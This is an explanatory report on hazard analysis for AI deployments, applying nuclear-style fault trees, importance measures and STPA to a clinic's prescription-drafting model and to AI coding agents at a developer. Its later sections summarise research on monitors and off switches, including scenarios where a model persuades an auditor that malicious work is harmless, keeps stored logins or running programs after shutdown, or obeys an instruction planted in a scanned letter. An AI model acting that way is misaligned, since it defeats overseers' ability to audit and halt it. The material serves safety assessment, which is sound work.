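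Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of analysis to software in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, adding software failures to fault trees of digital reactor controls. In their case studies, they found single points of failure in the software and common causes that could disable several redundant parts.

### How often the two checks fail together

Assume that the language model makes a harmful error in 1 order out of 1,000, or 1,000 wrong drafts a year. Assume also that each check misses 1 wrong draft in 100 and, for now, that the pharmacist corrects everything the checks flag. If the two checks miss wrong drafts independently, the number of wrong orders reaching the pharmacy is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

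That figure is too low, because both checks take their settings from the same store. Someone might enter a dose limit in grams instead of milligrams. The dose checker would then pass overdoses, and so would the screening model if its instructions quote the same limit.

A common way to allow for this is the beta-factor method. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. If *q* is the probability that one check misses an error, the probability that both miss it is approximately:

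βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared cause, which defeats both checks at once, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. If 10% of each check's misses come from the configuration store, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.00108. With 1,000 wrong drafts a year, about 1.1 wrong orders now get through, roughly eleven times as many as before. Improving the checks individually would hardly help, because even if engineers eliminated every separate miss, 1.0 of the 1.1 would remain.

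The 10% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 1% the clinic would have about 0.2 wrong orders a year from this path, and at 50% about 5. Nuclear engineers have published manuals on common cause failures, such as NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, but the data for software are poor. Bao and colleagues modified the beta-factor method for software and warn that they had very limited design information and test data.

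The remaining part of the calculation covers errors in the record feed. Assume that in 1 of every 100,000 orders, the record is wrong in a way that misleads the language model and gets past both checks. For instance, the feed might mix up two patients with the same name, so that one patient's record shows the other's dose. The language model then renews that dose. The dose checker passes it because it is within the limits and matches the record, and the screening model flags nothing. At a million orders a year, 10 orders with record errors of this kind would get through.

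| Path to a wrong order | Calculation | Wrong orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | 1,000,000 × 0.00001 | 10 |
| Model error and configuration fault | 1,000 × 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Model error and two separate misses | 1,000 × 0.000081 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 11.1 |

The feed goes wrong a hundred times less often than the language model but causes about nine times as many wrong orders, because no check catches its errors before they reach the patient. It would remain the largest source of wrong orders unless its error rate fell to around 1 order in a million.

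The total is still too low because it leaves out half of the cut sets. The clinic has no figures for the order-entry tool or for wrongly issued permissions, but the pharmacist's errors are easier to estimate. The checks send her about 999 wrong drafts a year, and she is the only remaining protection against them. If she approves 1 in 100 by mistake, that adds another 10 wrong orders, as many as the feed causes.

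### Measuring how much each component matters

Risk analysts have two standard measures of a component's importance. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing the component's failure. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the total risk would increase if the component were certain to fail. The first measure is useful for deciding which components to improve, and the second for deciding which must not get worse.

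The record feed has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 10 ÷ 11.1, or 0.90, meaning a perfect feed would remove nine tenths of the wrong orders in the total.

The dose checker's risk achievement worth is 1.8. If it never caught anything, only the screening model could stop the language model's 1,000 errors from reaching the pharmacy, and it would miss 10 of them. The feed would still add its own 10, making 20 a year, which is 1.8 times the original 11.1.

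| Component | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Record feed | 0.90 | About 90,000 |
| Language model | 0.10 | 98 |
| Configuration store (fault that blinds both checks) | 0.09 | 91 |
| Dose checker | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Screening model | 0.10 | 1.8 |

The first column sums to more than 1 because a cut set with several members counts towards each of those members. The feed's very large figure in the second column is calculated as if every record were wrong, so it mainly measures how rare such errors are now.

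American reactor owners use these measures under 10 CFR 50.69, the regulation that followed the South Texas exemption from special treatment. The NRC put no numerical thresholds in the regulation itself. They are in NEI's guideline, which the NRC accepted for trial use in 2006 as one suitable method, leaving owners free to propose others. Under NEI's criteria, a component is a candidate for the "safety-significant" group if it exceeds any one of these values:

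- a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005, added up over all the ways the component can fail
- a risk achievement worth of 2 for a failure of the component alone
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a common-cause failure that includes it

The last threshold is higher because a common-cause failure disables two or more redundant parts at once, so it has a greater effect. NEI illustrates the criteria with a valve that has two redundant partners. The valve's risk achievement worth is only 1.7 when it fails alone, but the figure for all three valves failing together is 54. The valve qualifies on both that common-cause figure and its Fussell-Vesely importance, which is about 0.011. Similarly, the clinic's dose checker has a risk achievement worth of 1.8 when it fails alone, but the figure for the configuration fault that disables both it and the screening model is 91.

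Every component in the clinic's table exceeds 0.005, so that threshold doesn't distinguish between them. NEI took its values from earlier nuclear applications, where a risk model covers far more equipment than the clinic's does. An assessor with nine components would do better to use the measures for ranking and ignore the cut-offs.

One large contributor to the total risk can also hide the importance of the others. NEI warns about this for plants where a deliberately pessimistic estimate of flooding dominates the total, and tells analysts to calculate the importance measures both with and without flooding. At the clinic, leaving out the feed raises the dose checker's risk achievement worth from 1.8 to 9.3, above the threshold of 2. An assessor who looked only at the first figure could have decided that the dose checker hardly mattered, when that figure depended on a guess about the feed.

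Falling below the thresholds isn't enough to decide the matter for a reactor part either. Analysts repeat the calculation with human error rates and common-cause failure rates set very high and then very low, and with no equipment out for maintenance. An expert panel, required by the NRC, then reviews the result. At the clinic, repeating the calculation with a high human error rate would have exposed the assumption about the pharmacist.

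### A pass for spurious action

All six cut sets lead to a wrong order. The other harm, a patient going without a medicine, has its own cut sets, and an assessor who considers only missed errors won't find them.

Suppose a patient on an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, has two days' supply left. The screening model flags her renewal because the dose, though correct, looks high for her age. The order joins the pharmacist's queue on Friday evening, and nobody looks at it until Monday. By then she has been without an important drug for a day, even though no record was wrong and no software crashed.

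We can illustrate the scale with more invented figures. If each check wrongly flags 1 correct order in 200, about 10,000 correct orders a year go to the pharmacist, along with about 1,000 wrong ones. She gets about 30 flags a day, and ten out of eleven are false alarms. If 1 false alarm in 100 involves an urgent medicine, and she reviews 95% of those in time, five patients a year don't get an urgent medicine when they need it. The checks would then cause harm on a scale comparable to that of the 11 wrong orders.

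The clinic could hold an order only when *both* checks flag it. Assuming the checks are independent, false alarms would drop from 10,000 a year to about 25. But wrong orders getting past the checks would rise from 0.1 a year to about 20, because an order would go through if either check missed the error. No setting minimises both false alarms and missed errors, and a supplier who quotes only the rate of missed errors leaves out the false alarms.

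The configuration store appears here again. If someone enters the screening threshold as 0.05 instead of 0.5, the model may start flagging nearly every order, and a pharmacist used to 30 orders a day would receive about 2,700. That one error would both delay the urgent order and overload the pharmacist who could release it, so the configuration store is the only member of this cut set.

Other components can stop a renewal without good reason. The feed can show a current prescription as cancelled, the identity service can lock out the order-entry tool, and a full disk on the log server can halt every order. Some causes don't look like safety matters. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes reusable software components for AI agents, including one that controls spending by blocking calls to the language model once a budget runs out. At the clinic, that could stop renewals for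 the last three days of an expensive month. Yu also notes that a guard against malicious instructions can block legitimate requests.

### Assigning the classes

Once the cut sets are known, the assessor can ask the three scoping questions of each component, about starting harm, supporting safeguards and spurious action. NEI similarly decides whether a risk model covers a piece of equipment by asking whether the equipment can cause initiating events, prevent severe accidents, or support other equipment that does either. None of NEI's questions specifically addresses spurious action, so an analyst would have to remember to count it as a possible initiating event.

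All nine of the clinic's components get at least one "yes". That is no surprise in such a small deployment, and it means the classes have to do the sorting. Severity alone won't, because a wrong dose can kill and nearly every component can contribute to one. The clinic therefore also considers what else must go wrong before a patient comes to harm:

- **Class 1:** the component can harm a patient with no other failure, or can remove both checks at once. Outsiders examine the whole component and collect their own evidence.
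- **Class 2:** harm requires at least one failure elsewhere. Outsiders review the functions that matter and the builders' tests of them.
- **Class 3:** the component has no realistic path to harm. The builders' ordinary testing is enough.

| Component | Role | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record feed | Can start harm; both checks rely on it; can show a current prescription as cancelled | 1 | One wrong record can get past everything |
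| Order-entry tool | Can start harm; holds drafts for the checks; could send an order nobody requested | 1 | Nothing checks an order after the tool writes it |
| Configuration store | Both checks rely on it; a bad setting can hold up thousands of orders | 1 | One edit can blind both checks or bury the pharmacist |
| Identity service | Both checks rely on it; can lock everyone out | 1 | A wrong permission lets drafts skip both checks |
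| Language model | Can start harm; could renew a drug nobody requested | 2 | Two checks stand between its errors and the patient |
| Dose checker | Safeguard; can block a correct order | 2 | Harm also requires a model error or a late pharmacist |
| Screening model | Safeguard; can block a correct order | 2 | The same as for the dose checker |
| Pharmacist | Safeguard; can cancel a correct order | 2 | A wrong order reaches her only after a model error |
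| Logs | The order-entry tool relies on them; a full disk stops all orders | 2 | Staff would notice and could phone urgent orders through |

The language model, which many people would have put in class 1, is in class 2 only because of the two checks. If they stopped working, it would send about 1,000 wrong orders a year to the pharmacy. The configuration store is in class 1 because it can defeat both checks together. The nuclear rule that a support component starts in the class of whatever it supports would have put the store in class 2 with the checks.

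Components in a lower class should still be checked. In *Seismic Assessment Guidelines for Structures, Systems, and Components*, Graf, Cappa and colleagues (2024) discuss reactor equipment that is officially safety-related but of low significance. It must still work during and after an earthquake, but the owner needs only "reasonable confidence" that it will, rather than the stricter "reasonable assurance". The owner may, for example, use shake-table tests that manufacturers carried out on equipment for Californian hospitals. In the clinic's case, the logs would have to stay on, but reviewers could accept the log supplier's own test results.

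### Barriers that would lower a class

The classes describe the current design, and changing that design may be cheaper than assuring every component in class 1. For the record feed, the clinic could add a small program that compares the dose in the record with the dose the patient last collected, taken from the pharmacy's own dispensing history, which doesn't rely on the feed. The program would catch the mix-up between two patients with the same name, but it would miss a case where a specialist halved the dose last week and the record still shows the old one, because the pharmacy's history would show the old dose too.

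If the comparison catches 9 out of 10 wrong records, the wrong orders caused by the feed fall from 10 a year to 1, and the total falls from 11.1 to 2.1. The feed can then move to class 2. The comparison program belongs in class 1 under the isolation rule for linking components of different classes, but it is short enough for someone to examine completely.

The new barrier needs its own spurious-action pass. It will flag every renewal where a doctor has deliberately changed the dose. If that happens in 1 renewal in 100, the pharmacist gets another 10,000 flags a year and her queue nearly doubles. The clinic might have to hire a second pharmacist to benefit from the barrier.

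The other class 1 components have simpler remedies. A separate program could read each order back from the pharmacy's queue and compare it with the draft that passed the checks. The pharmacy's system could refuse orders from any account except the order-entry tool's. The dose checker could keep its limits in its own store, where two people must approve every change. If that cut the shared fraction of misses from 10% to 1%, wrong orders from joint misses would fall from 1.1 a year to 0.2. A day's worth of log storage inside the order-entry tool would probably justify putting the logs in class 3.

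The NRC requires reactor owners to classify entire systems, so they cannot classify only the parts they hope to downgrade. The clinic should follow the same rule. Otherwise, somebody could quickly move the logs to class 3 and never classify the configuration store.

### Where the method fails

The most serious weakness is that the graph may be missing an arrow, because an assessor can't trace a dependency that nobody drew and the calculation won't reveal the omission. The clinic's own graph omits the companies that supply the two language models, whereas Yu's map of the parties on which an agent system depends includes both the model provider and the tool provider. If the clinic rents both models from one company, they may share blind spots. The screening model might then miss half of the first model's errors, instead of the 1 in 100 assumed in the calculation, and that path alone would produce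 5 wrong orders a year.

Some components are also hard to draw as a single box. Yu reports that in current agent frameworks, developers scatter permission checks across the code for many tools. A box labelled "permission check" might stand for twenty pieces of code, one of them out of date. One way to look for missing arrows is to switch off components one at a time in a test copy of the deployment and see what stops working. This finds components that need each other to run, but not a component that keeps running on bad data, which was the problem with the record feed.

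The next weakness is that the probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain for software. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reported in its 2012 guide *Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control* that there was no generally accepted way to determine failure probabilities for digital systems. Engineers estimate hardware failure rates from experience of ageing and wear, but software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start.

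EPRI suggests starting with a crude model, varying the numbers to see which ones affect the result, and adding detail only there. If the risk is low mainly because of protections outside the digital system, the exact figures for the software matter little. The clinic's analysis does reasonably well on this test because the feed ranks first over a wide range of values. However, the pharmacist's error rate changes the total so much that the clinic should measure it, perhaps by adding known errors to her queue.

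The list of cut sets is the most dependable product of the analysis because it doesn't depend on any probabilities. Reactor owners who lack a full probabilistic model for a hazard, such as earthquakes, may use simpler methods, but the NRC then won't let them relax requirements for any equipment those methods rely on. A similar rule would suit AI deployments. If a component appears in a short cut set, no one should lower its class based on a guessed probability.

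The graph can also change while the deployment is running. The NRC expects reactor owners to review their classifications at least once every two refuelling outages, or every few years, and inspectors following NRC (2021) check that owners adjust them as performance data come in. These rules may change soon, because the agency proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor regulations in July 2026 and hopes to send its commissioners a final version around the end of the year, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Even so, reactor equipment changes slowly enough for periodic review to make sense.

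An agent that chooses its own tools can add a dependency in the middle of a task. If the record feed is slow, the clinic's language model might look for the dose in a shared folder of old letters. For that order, the folder becomes as important as the feed, but the dependency graph doesn't include it. The clinic can prevent this with a fixed list of what the model may access. Yu describes a component that compares every tool call with lists of permitted files, commands and internet domains, and rejects anything else. The assessor can then use these lists to draw a graph of everything the model could use, however rarely it does, although permissions can combine to allow more than any single entry suggests. Yu lists the loss of capability as a drawback of the design. In the clinic, patients will have to wait when the feed is slow.

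## Hazard analyses of control and feedback in AI deployments

The clinic's cut sets all combine things that go wrong, such as a corrupted record, a missed error or a misplaced permission. Some safety engineers object that people can also be harmed when every component meets its specification. If they are right, even a carefully compiled list of failing parts is incomplete.

The clinic could easily have such an accident. Suppose the record feed copies hospital records every night, as specified. One morning a specialist halves a patient's dose, and at noon the patient asks for a renewal. The language model drafts an order for the old dose. The order matches the clinic's copy of the record, so both checks pass it and the pharmacy fills it. An analyst could add "record out of date" to the fault tree, but wouldn't think of it by imagining each component broken in turn.

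*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a real case in which a spacecraft's landing legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration set off a touchdown signal, and the onboard computer, which was programmed to cut the thrusters on touchdown, did so in mid-air. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, give the craft's height at that moment as 40 metres above the surface.

The *STPA Primer*, a teaching text, calls these "component interaction accidents" and distinguishes them from accidents in which a part fails. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) extend the point to AI agents in *Beyond Component Testing*. They write that agents often fail because of how planning, memory, tools and users interact, so good test results for each component are not enough to support a claim about the whole system.

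### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding both kinds of accident. Analysts treat safety as a control problem, in which someone or something must keep the system out of dangerous states and needs accurate information to do so. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses, which are unacceptable outcomes. For the clinic, these are that a patient takes a wrong dose or goes without a medicine. They then list the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss, such as "the pharmacy's queue contains an order that differs from the doctor's current instructions". This hazard doesn't specify a component, so it covers the out-of-date record as well as the corrupted one. The analysts reverse the hazard to get a constraint, which is that every order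 in the queue must match the doctor's current instructions. They add a backup constraint that if an order doesn't match, someone must withdraw it before the patient collects it.

Next, the analysts draw the **control structure**, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Each has a "process model", meaning its representation of the thing it controls, and a rule for choosing what to do. The lander's computer had a sound rule but an incorrect process model.

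**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts consider four ways each command could be dangerous. At the clinic, one command is a check's instruction to hold an order for the pharmacist.

| How the hold becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The screening model passes an order for a drug that the patient is allergic to |
| It happens when it shouldn't | A check holds a correct order for an urgent medicine |
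| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The flag arrives after the order-entry tool has written the order to the pharmacy |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | An order flagged on Friday evening waits until Monday |

This analysis covers spurious action by default, whereas an assessor using a fault tree for wrong orders had to remember to check for it separately.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal procedure for this, which sorts the explanations into four classes. For the order that waits all weekend, they might be:

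1. The pharmacist has accurate information but makes the wrong decision, because the clinic's rules tell her to review flags in order of arrival.
2. She lacks information, because her screen doesn't show how many days' supply the patient has left.
3. She releases the order promptly, but the order-entry tool sends released orders only once a day.
4. The order reaches the pharmacy on Saturday, and the pharmacy is shut.

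Nothing has broken in any of these scenarios. All four could still occur even if tests of the screening model, the order-entry tool and the pharmacist's competence found no faults.

### A scope made of controllers, feedback and delays

The clinic's fault tree produced a list of parts: the record feed, the order-entry tool, the configuration store and the identity service. STPA gives an assessor a different list.

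| Item | Kind | What the assessor would check |
|---|---|---|
| The person who sets the dose limits | Controller | Who this is, and whether they ever learn what a change did |
| The display of the patient's remaining supply | Feedback | Whether the pharmacist can see it and whether it is right |
| Confirmation that the patient collected the medicine | Feedback | Whether it exists at all |
| The gap between nightly copies of the records | Delay | How many renewals fall into it |
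| The wait between a flag and a decision | Delay | Whether the longest wait is shorter than the shortest remaining supply |

Several of these entries are components, and an assessor can give them a safety class. But a feedback path that nobody built cannot fail, so no list of failing parts will include it, and an outsider has nothing to test until somebody builds it.

The delays lead to a simple condition for any safeguard that works by stopping something:

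time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

A safeguard can meet its specification and still violate this condition. If the clinic's monitoring staff notice a bad batch of orders within an hour but the pharmacy dispenses within half an hour, their alarm can come too late to prevent the accident.

### STPA applied to an AI research assistant

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an imaginary deployment in which an AI company uses an advanced model internally for research. The model can run experiments, edit confidential code and browse the web, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the model. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this deployment (a structured argument, with evidence, that it was safe enough for its stated use), so Mylius could compare his results with theirs.

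He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then analyzed one pair, in which the company loses intellectual property because the model sends code outside the company. His control structure includes the user, the model, two monitoring models, a human auditor, the software that passes work between them, and the team that maintains the safeguards. He chose four of the resulting unsafe actions to explore as a cross-section, not because they were the worst.

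In one scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because a research deadline is close, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on it. In another, the software orders the model's memory wiped between tasks, but a bug makes the wipe fail, and nobody notices because there is no signal to confirm that the memory is empty. In a third, the model persuades the human auditor that malicious work is harmless. This requires both a persuadable auditor and a channel through which the model's text reaches them, so an assessor who examined the people and the software separately could miss it.

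The earlier safety case was a sketch and wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is only modest evidence for STPA. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He claims more firmly that using a fixed set of prompts for every command lets people see which prompts the analysts have considered. After a free discussion among experts, nobody can tell what they failed to discuss.

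As an example of the effort involved, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, was one of the two people who reported the pilot, so a count from someone with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

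### An AI developer reconstructed from public documents

The most extensive work of this kind is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They define loss of control as people no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They studied AI coding agents inside a generic company that develops advanced models. They didn't have access to a real company, so they based this one on published safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and other public material. They assumed that it had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for the agents.

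Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that are still mostly plans. Analysts take a description of how a system is supposed to run and check whether each control loop is complete. AI developers don't publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from the developers' documents and enacted law. They turned it into a table of 21 rows, each listing a controller, a command, the thing it controls and the feedback. Where the sources didn't specify an element, they wrote "absent" rather than filling the gap.

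This produced about 50 items that were incomplete or inconsistent. The public record was fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement, and much thinner about who decides. Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it drops
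- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The sources named four mechanisms that enforce rules on the agents: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running software. But they didn't identify who wrote the rules. An assessor could find no flaws in a sandbox's code while its list of allowed websites grows every month. Code reviewers wouldn't catch this, because they look at each change separately rather than at the cumulative effect.

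Carlucci and colleagues also report that no named role can narrow deployment, although an executive-level safety officer can widen it by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. However, their own table gives the safety officer authority to restrict deployment scope as part of larger scaling decisions, so the gap is narrower than their summary suggests. The public record does not name anyone who can pause or restrict a model that is already in use.

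They add that companies may have these loops without disclosing them. An outside assessor can still use the result by asking a company who can switch the system off and how those people would know that they should. A company can answer that in an afternoon.

The STPA simplifies the developer to three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself) acting on the company's code. It covers the agent's commands as well as the humans', and highlights the case where the safety team shuts down an agent too late. It assumes that a human sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends, but some agents work alone for hours or a whole day. The monitors also review actions after they happen, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use.

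The list of loss scenarios could serve as a test plan for an off switch. In one scenario, the engineer withdraws a permission, but the agent still has a stored login from before the change. In another, the agent shuts down, but programs it started keep running. In a third, a shutdown on a false alarm interrupts a change halfway and corrupts the system, and staff then hesitate to use the switch again.

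### Safeguards that wear down in ordinary use

The team's third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for harm that builds up without any failure or obviously bad decision. Analysts describe the activities in the work, how each normally varies, and which ones feed into which. They then consider what happens if several are only just acceptable on the same day.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities and kept four patterns. In the pattern most important for scoping, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and review more and more code with the same number of people. Each adjustment is sensible by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressures and weaken protection, which makes the pattern a common cause that acts over months. In their model, one activity, setting policies and permissions, feeds the instructions,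 sandboxes, review rules and alarm thresholds. It occupies the same position as the clinic's configuration store.

The other patterns are easier to miss. When the company upgrades the model, the monitors are still tuned to the old one. As agents write more of the tests and documentation, people come to judge later work by the agents' habits. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with the code tends to confirm the explanation, even when there is plenty of time to review.

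FRAM suited the case less well than STPA. Its users normally watch people at work, but the team had only documents. FRAM also assumes that technology behaves predictably, an assumption the team had to drop for AI agents. It further assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it cannot cover an agent that deliberately evades them. The team discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

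To detect drift, they recommend measuring the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the volume of agent-written code per reviewer. A confidential auditor could receive the full measurements and the public a summary. Such measurements would fill a gap. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concerned agents' behaviour and only 14 concerned whether evidence stays valid over time. The difference is large, although a single reviewer chose the papers and the counts measure how much attention each topic received, not the quality of the research.

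### What a failure-based analysis still does better

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they present their analysis as one defensible version. They didn't rank their findings because that would require data on frequencies and consequences that only developers have. They used language models to generate about 250 loss scenarios and group them into about 30 types, which may have skewed what they considered.

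An engineer who prefers fault trees can object that hazard analyses of control and feedback rely too much on judgement. Drawing a tree also takes judgement, but two analysts who agree on a tree will calculate the same cut sets. The importance measures then show which component to examine first, and a reviewer who doubts the ranking can change a number and recalculate. If an analysis of control and feedback produces 30 scenario types without ranking them, an assessor with the budget to examine five has to guess which five.

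I think the engineer could also say, with some justification, that the objection to fault trees is overstated. A fault tree can include the event "shutdown arrives too late", and a monitor that takes 30 minutes has failed if its specification allows five. But somebody first has to realise that the specification needs a time limit, and STPA's prompts about timing are good at helping people notice this.

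Existing results do not yet show whether control analysis works better than a competent failure analysis. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees by argument, without trying one on the same developer, and Mylius compared STPA with an informal sketch. Both studies do show that control analysis finds things that tests of the model would miss.

The two approaches are closer in how easily they can be audited. An STPA record links every scenario to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss, so an outsider can follow the reasoning. Thomas designed his formal procedure partly so that reviewers could look for gaps, and partly to help beginners who get stuck. The procedure should reduce the differences between analysts, though it won't remove them.

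The INCOSE slides suggest why an assessor would want both fault trees and STPA. They show unsafe scenarios and scenarios involving failure as two overlapping circles. Fault trees cover the overlap, and STPA also covers the unsafe scenarios in which nothing fails. A sensible order is to do the STPA first, add its scenarios to the fault tree as events, and quantify those that can be measured.

The clinic's out-of-date records show how this works. STPA reveals the gap between nightly copies, which the fault tree could not have found. The clinic can then count how often a dose changes between a copy and a renewal. If this happens in 1 order in 50,000, it causes 20 wrong orders a year, more than the 11 from all the paths in the earlier calculation. The problem therefore belongs at the top of the list, which STPA alone could not have shown. Copying records every hour would reduce the 20 wrong orders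 to about one, assuming that changes and renewals are spread evenly over the day.

Some findings, such as a policy with no owner, cannot be usefully quantified. Keeping these on a separate list and requiring an answer to each is safer than entering a guess that could place them at the bottom of the ranking.

### Where the system ends, and what guards it

All of these methods depend on where the analysts draw the system's boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby make "What is the system?" the first of their four questions about AI assurance. They want the answer to include users who adapt a system to purposes its designers never intended, because most guidance on human error concerns trained operators and the public has had no training. Mylius drew his boundary around the AI company but analysed only the period after deployment, so a mistake in how the company tested its safeguards beforehand would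 lie outside his analysis. A workable rule is to include anyone who can command a safeguard, change its settings or cut off the information it receives.

A wide boundary makes the system harder to understand, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a separate guard. Engineers define an operating region where the system stays safe, then build a simple, thoroughly checked component to keep it there. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to protect a reactor without a detailed model of its core. Guards work best where checking a result is much easier than producing it.

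The clinic's dose checker is a guard of this kind, but it passed the out-of-date dose because it shares the model's record feed. A coding agent is harder to guard because nobody can write a short rule that distinguishes safe programs from harmful ones. A guard can still enforce narrower limits, such as which files the agent may open and how much data it may send out, if someone is responsible for those limits.

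In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of current AI safety cases, which is that AI researchers mostly argue that a model is safe because tests at deployment found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, they write, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument. They also criticise a proposal for separate safety cases for stages such as initial training, because it breaks up an evaluation that should cover the whole system. And they reject the idea that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak models, arguing that a more capable system needs a well-run organisation around it more than a weak one does.

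Their criticism mainly concerns what is missing over time. They say less about tools, permissions and data feeds, and both hazards in their example, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, start from what the model can do. An assessor who followed their advice could still overlook the clinic's record feed.

Mylius describes a way to include a deployment's surroundings in its safety case. The case starts from the claim that the deployment is safe in its setting and divides it into one claim for each loss, then for each hazard, control action, unsafe action and loss scenario. Evidence is attached only at the lowest level, to the loss scenario it is meant to rule out. The clinic's case would need evidence about the nightly copy of the records, and if someone changed the copying schedule, the clinic could see which claims to check again.

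## Failure data and experiments on how software differs from hardware

The clinic's calculation relied on a guess that 10% of each check's misses came from a cause the two checks shared. For pumps and valves, engineers can take that fraction from decades of maintenance records. Software records are much more limited, and the way software fails gives reason to expect a higher fraction.

### Random and systematic failure

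A pump bearing wears down until it seizes. Nobody can predict the day, but a company with a thousand pumps can predict roughly how many will seize next year. Engineers call this random failure. Two pumps built to the same drawings will usually seize on different days, so a second pump is good protection against losing the first.

Software mostly fails systematically. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that people can remove only by changing something like the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. Suppose the clinic's dose checker mishandles birth dates on 29 February. Every copy of the program has the same fault, so a backup reading the same record on another machine will make the same mistake at the same moment, and reinstalling the program won't help.

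Such a program still has a failure rate, but the randomness comes from its inputs. About 1 person in 1,461 was born on 29 February, so the checker fails on about that proportion of patients. If the clinic opened a service only for people with that birthday, the same code would fail on every patient there. A software failure rate therefore describes a program together with a particular stream of inputs, and it may be wrong for the same program at another clinic.

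Language models add some real randomness, because most deployments let the model choose partly by chance among likely words. The same request can produce a good order one time and a bad one the next. Asking twice may catch such an error, but it helps little when the model usually gets the question wrong.

### What separate programs still share

Engineers can protect two pumps from a single fire by putting them in different rooms, but physical separation does much less to keep programs from failing together. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a 2026 study by Idaho National Laboratory, explains why this worries reactor engineers about digital control. Older analog systems gave each function its own circuit, and the circuits often shared little beyond cable routes and power supplies, whereas digital systems run many functions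 on the same computers, sometimes with the same blocks of software.

The Idaho researchers also summarise a European review of 25 digital failures. In two similar events, overloaded processors blanked the operators' screens. In another, a communication hub failed and the backup processor could not take over, so the turbine shut down. One plant discovered years after installation that relays controlling its emergency diesel generators contained software, so until then nobody there could have traced a dependency on it.

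The same thing can happen at the clinic in several ways.

| What the programs share | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| A library (ready-made code that many programs use) | Both checks convert units with the same code, which rounds very small doses to zero |
| An account | Both checks log in under one account, and an administrator disables it |
| Memory or disk space | A reporting program uses up the memory, and both checks stop responding |
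| Configuration | Both checks read the same wrong drug code |
| An update channel | A faulty release of the dose checker reaches every clinic overnight |
| Text in the models' context | A scanned letter contains a sentence that both models treat as an instruction |
| A model provider | The provider replaces the model that both the drafting and the screening rely on |

A software supplier can change every copy of a program in a few minutes, which could introduce the same fault everywhere. Hardware has no close equivalent, since pumps across a country do not all wear out in one night. The clinic chain could slow the spread of an obvious fault by updating one site first and waiting a week, but this trial would miss a fault that appears only on 29 February unless it included that date.

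The last two rows of the table are specific to language models. In an ordinary program, nothing a doctor types in a comment field can change the dose limits. A language model reads all the text it receives for a task, called its context, and any of that text can influence what it does. Every component that can add text to the context therefore has some influence over the model. The assessor should draw an arrow for each of these components, even if its designers meant it only to supply information.

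A provider can also replace a model while keeping its name. The clinic's change log would not record this, although the component that drafts every order had changed. The clinic can ask for a contract that fixes the version, and it can run a set of orders with known answers every morning to look for differences. This test would not detect a change that affects only other kinds of order.

### What the records of US nuclear plants show

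US reactor owners must report certain equipment failures and safety problems to the NRC. The Idaho researchers searched the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "software" and "computer", read the 206 that matched, and confirmed that 43 involved digital control. Hardware failed in 23 of those 43 and software in 20. Digital failures caused 19 of the roughly 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns in those years.

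The digital share of the reports rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital reports rose only from 5 to 8.

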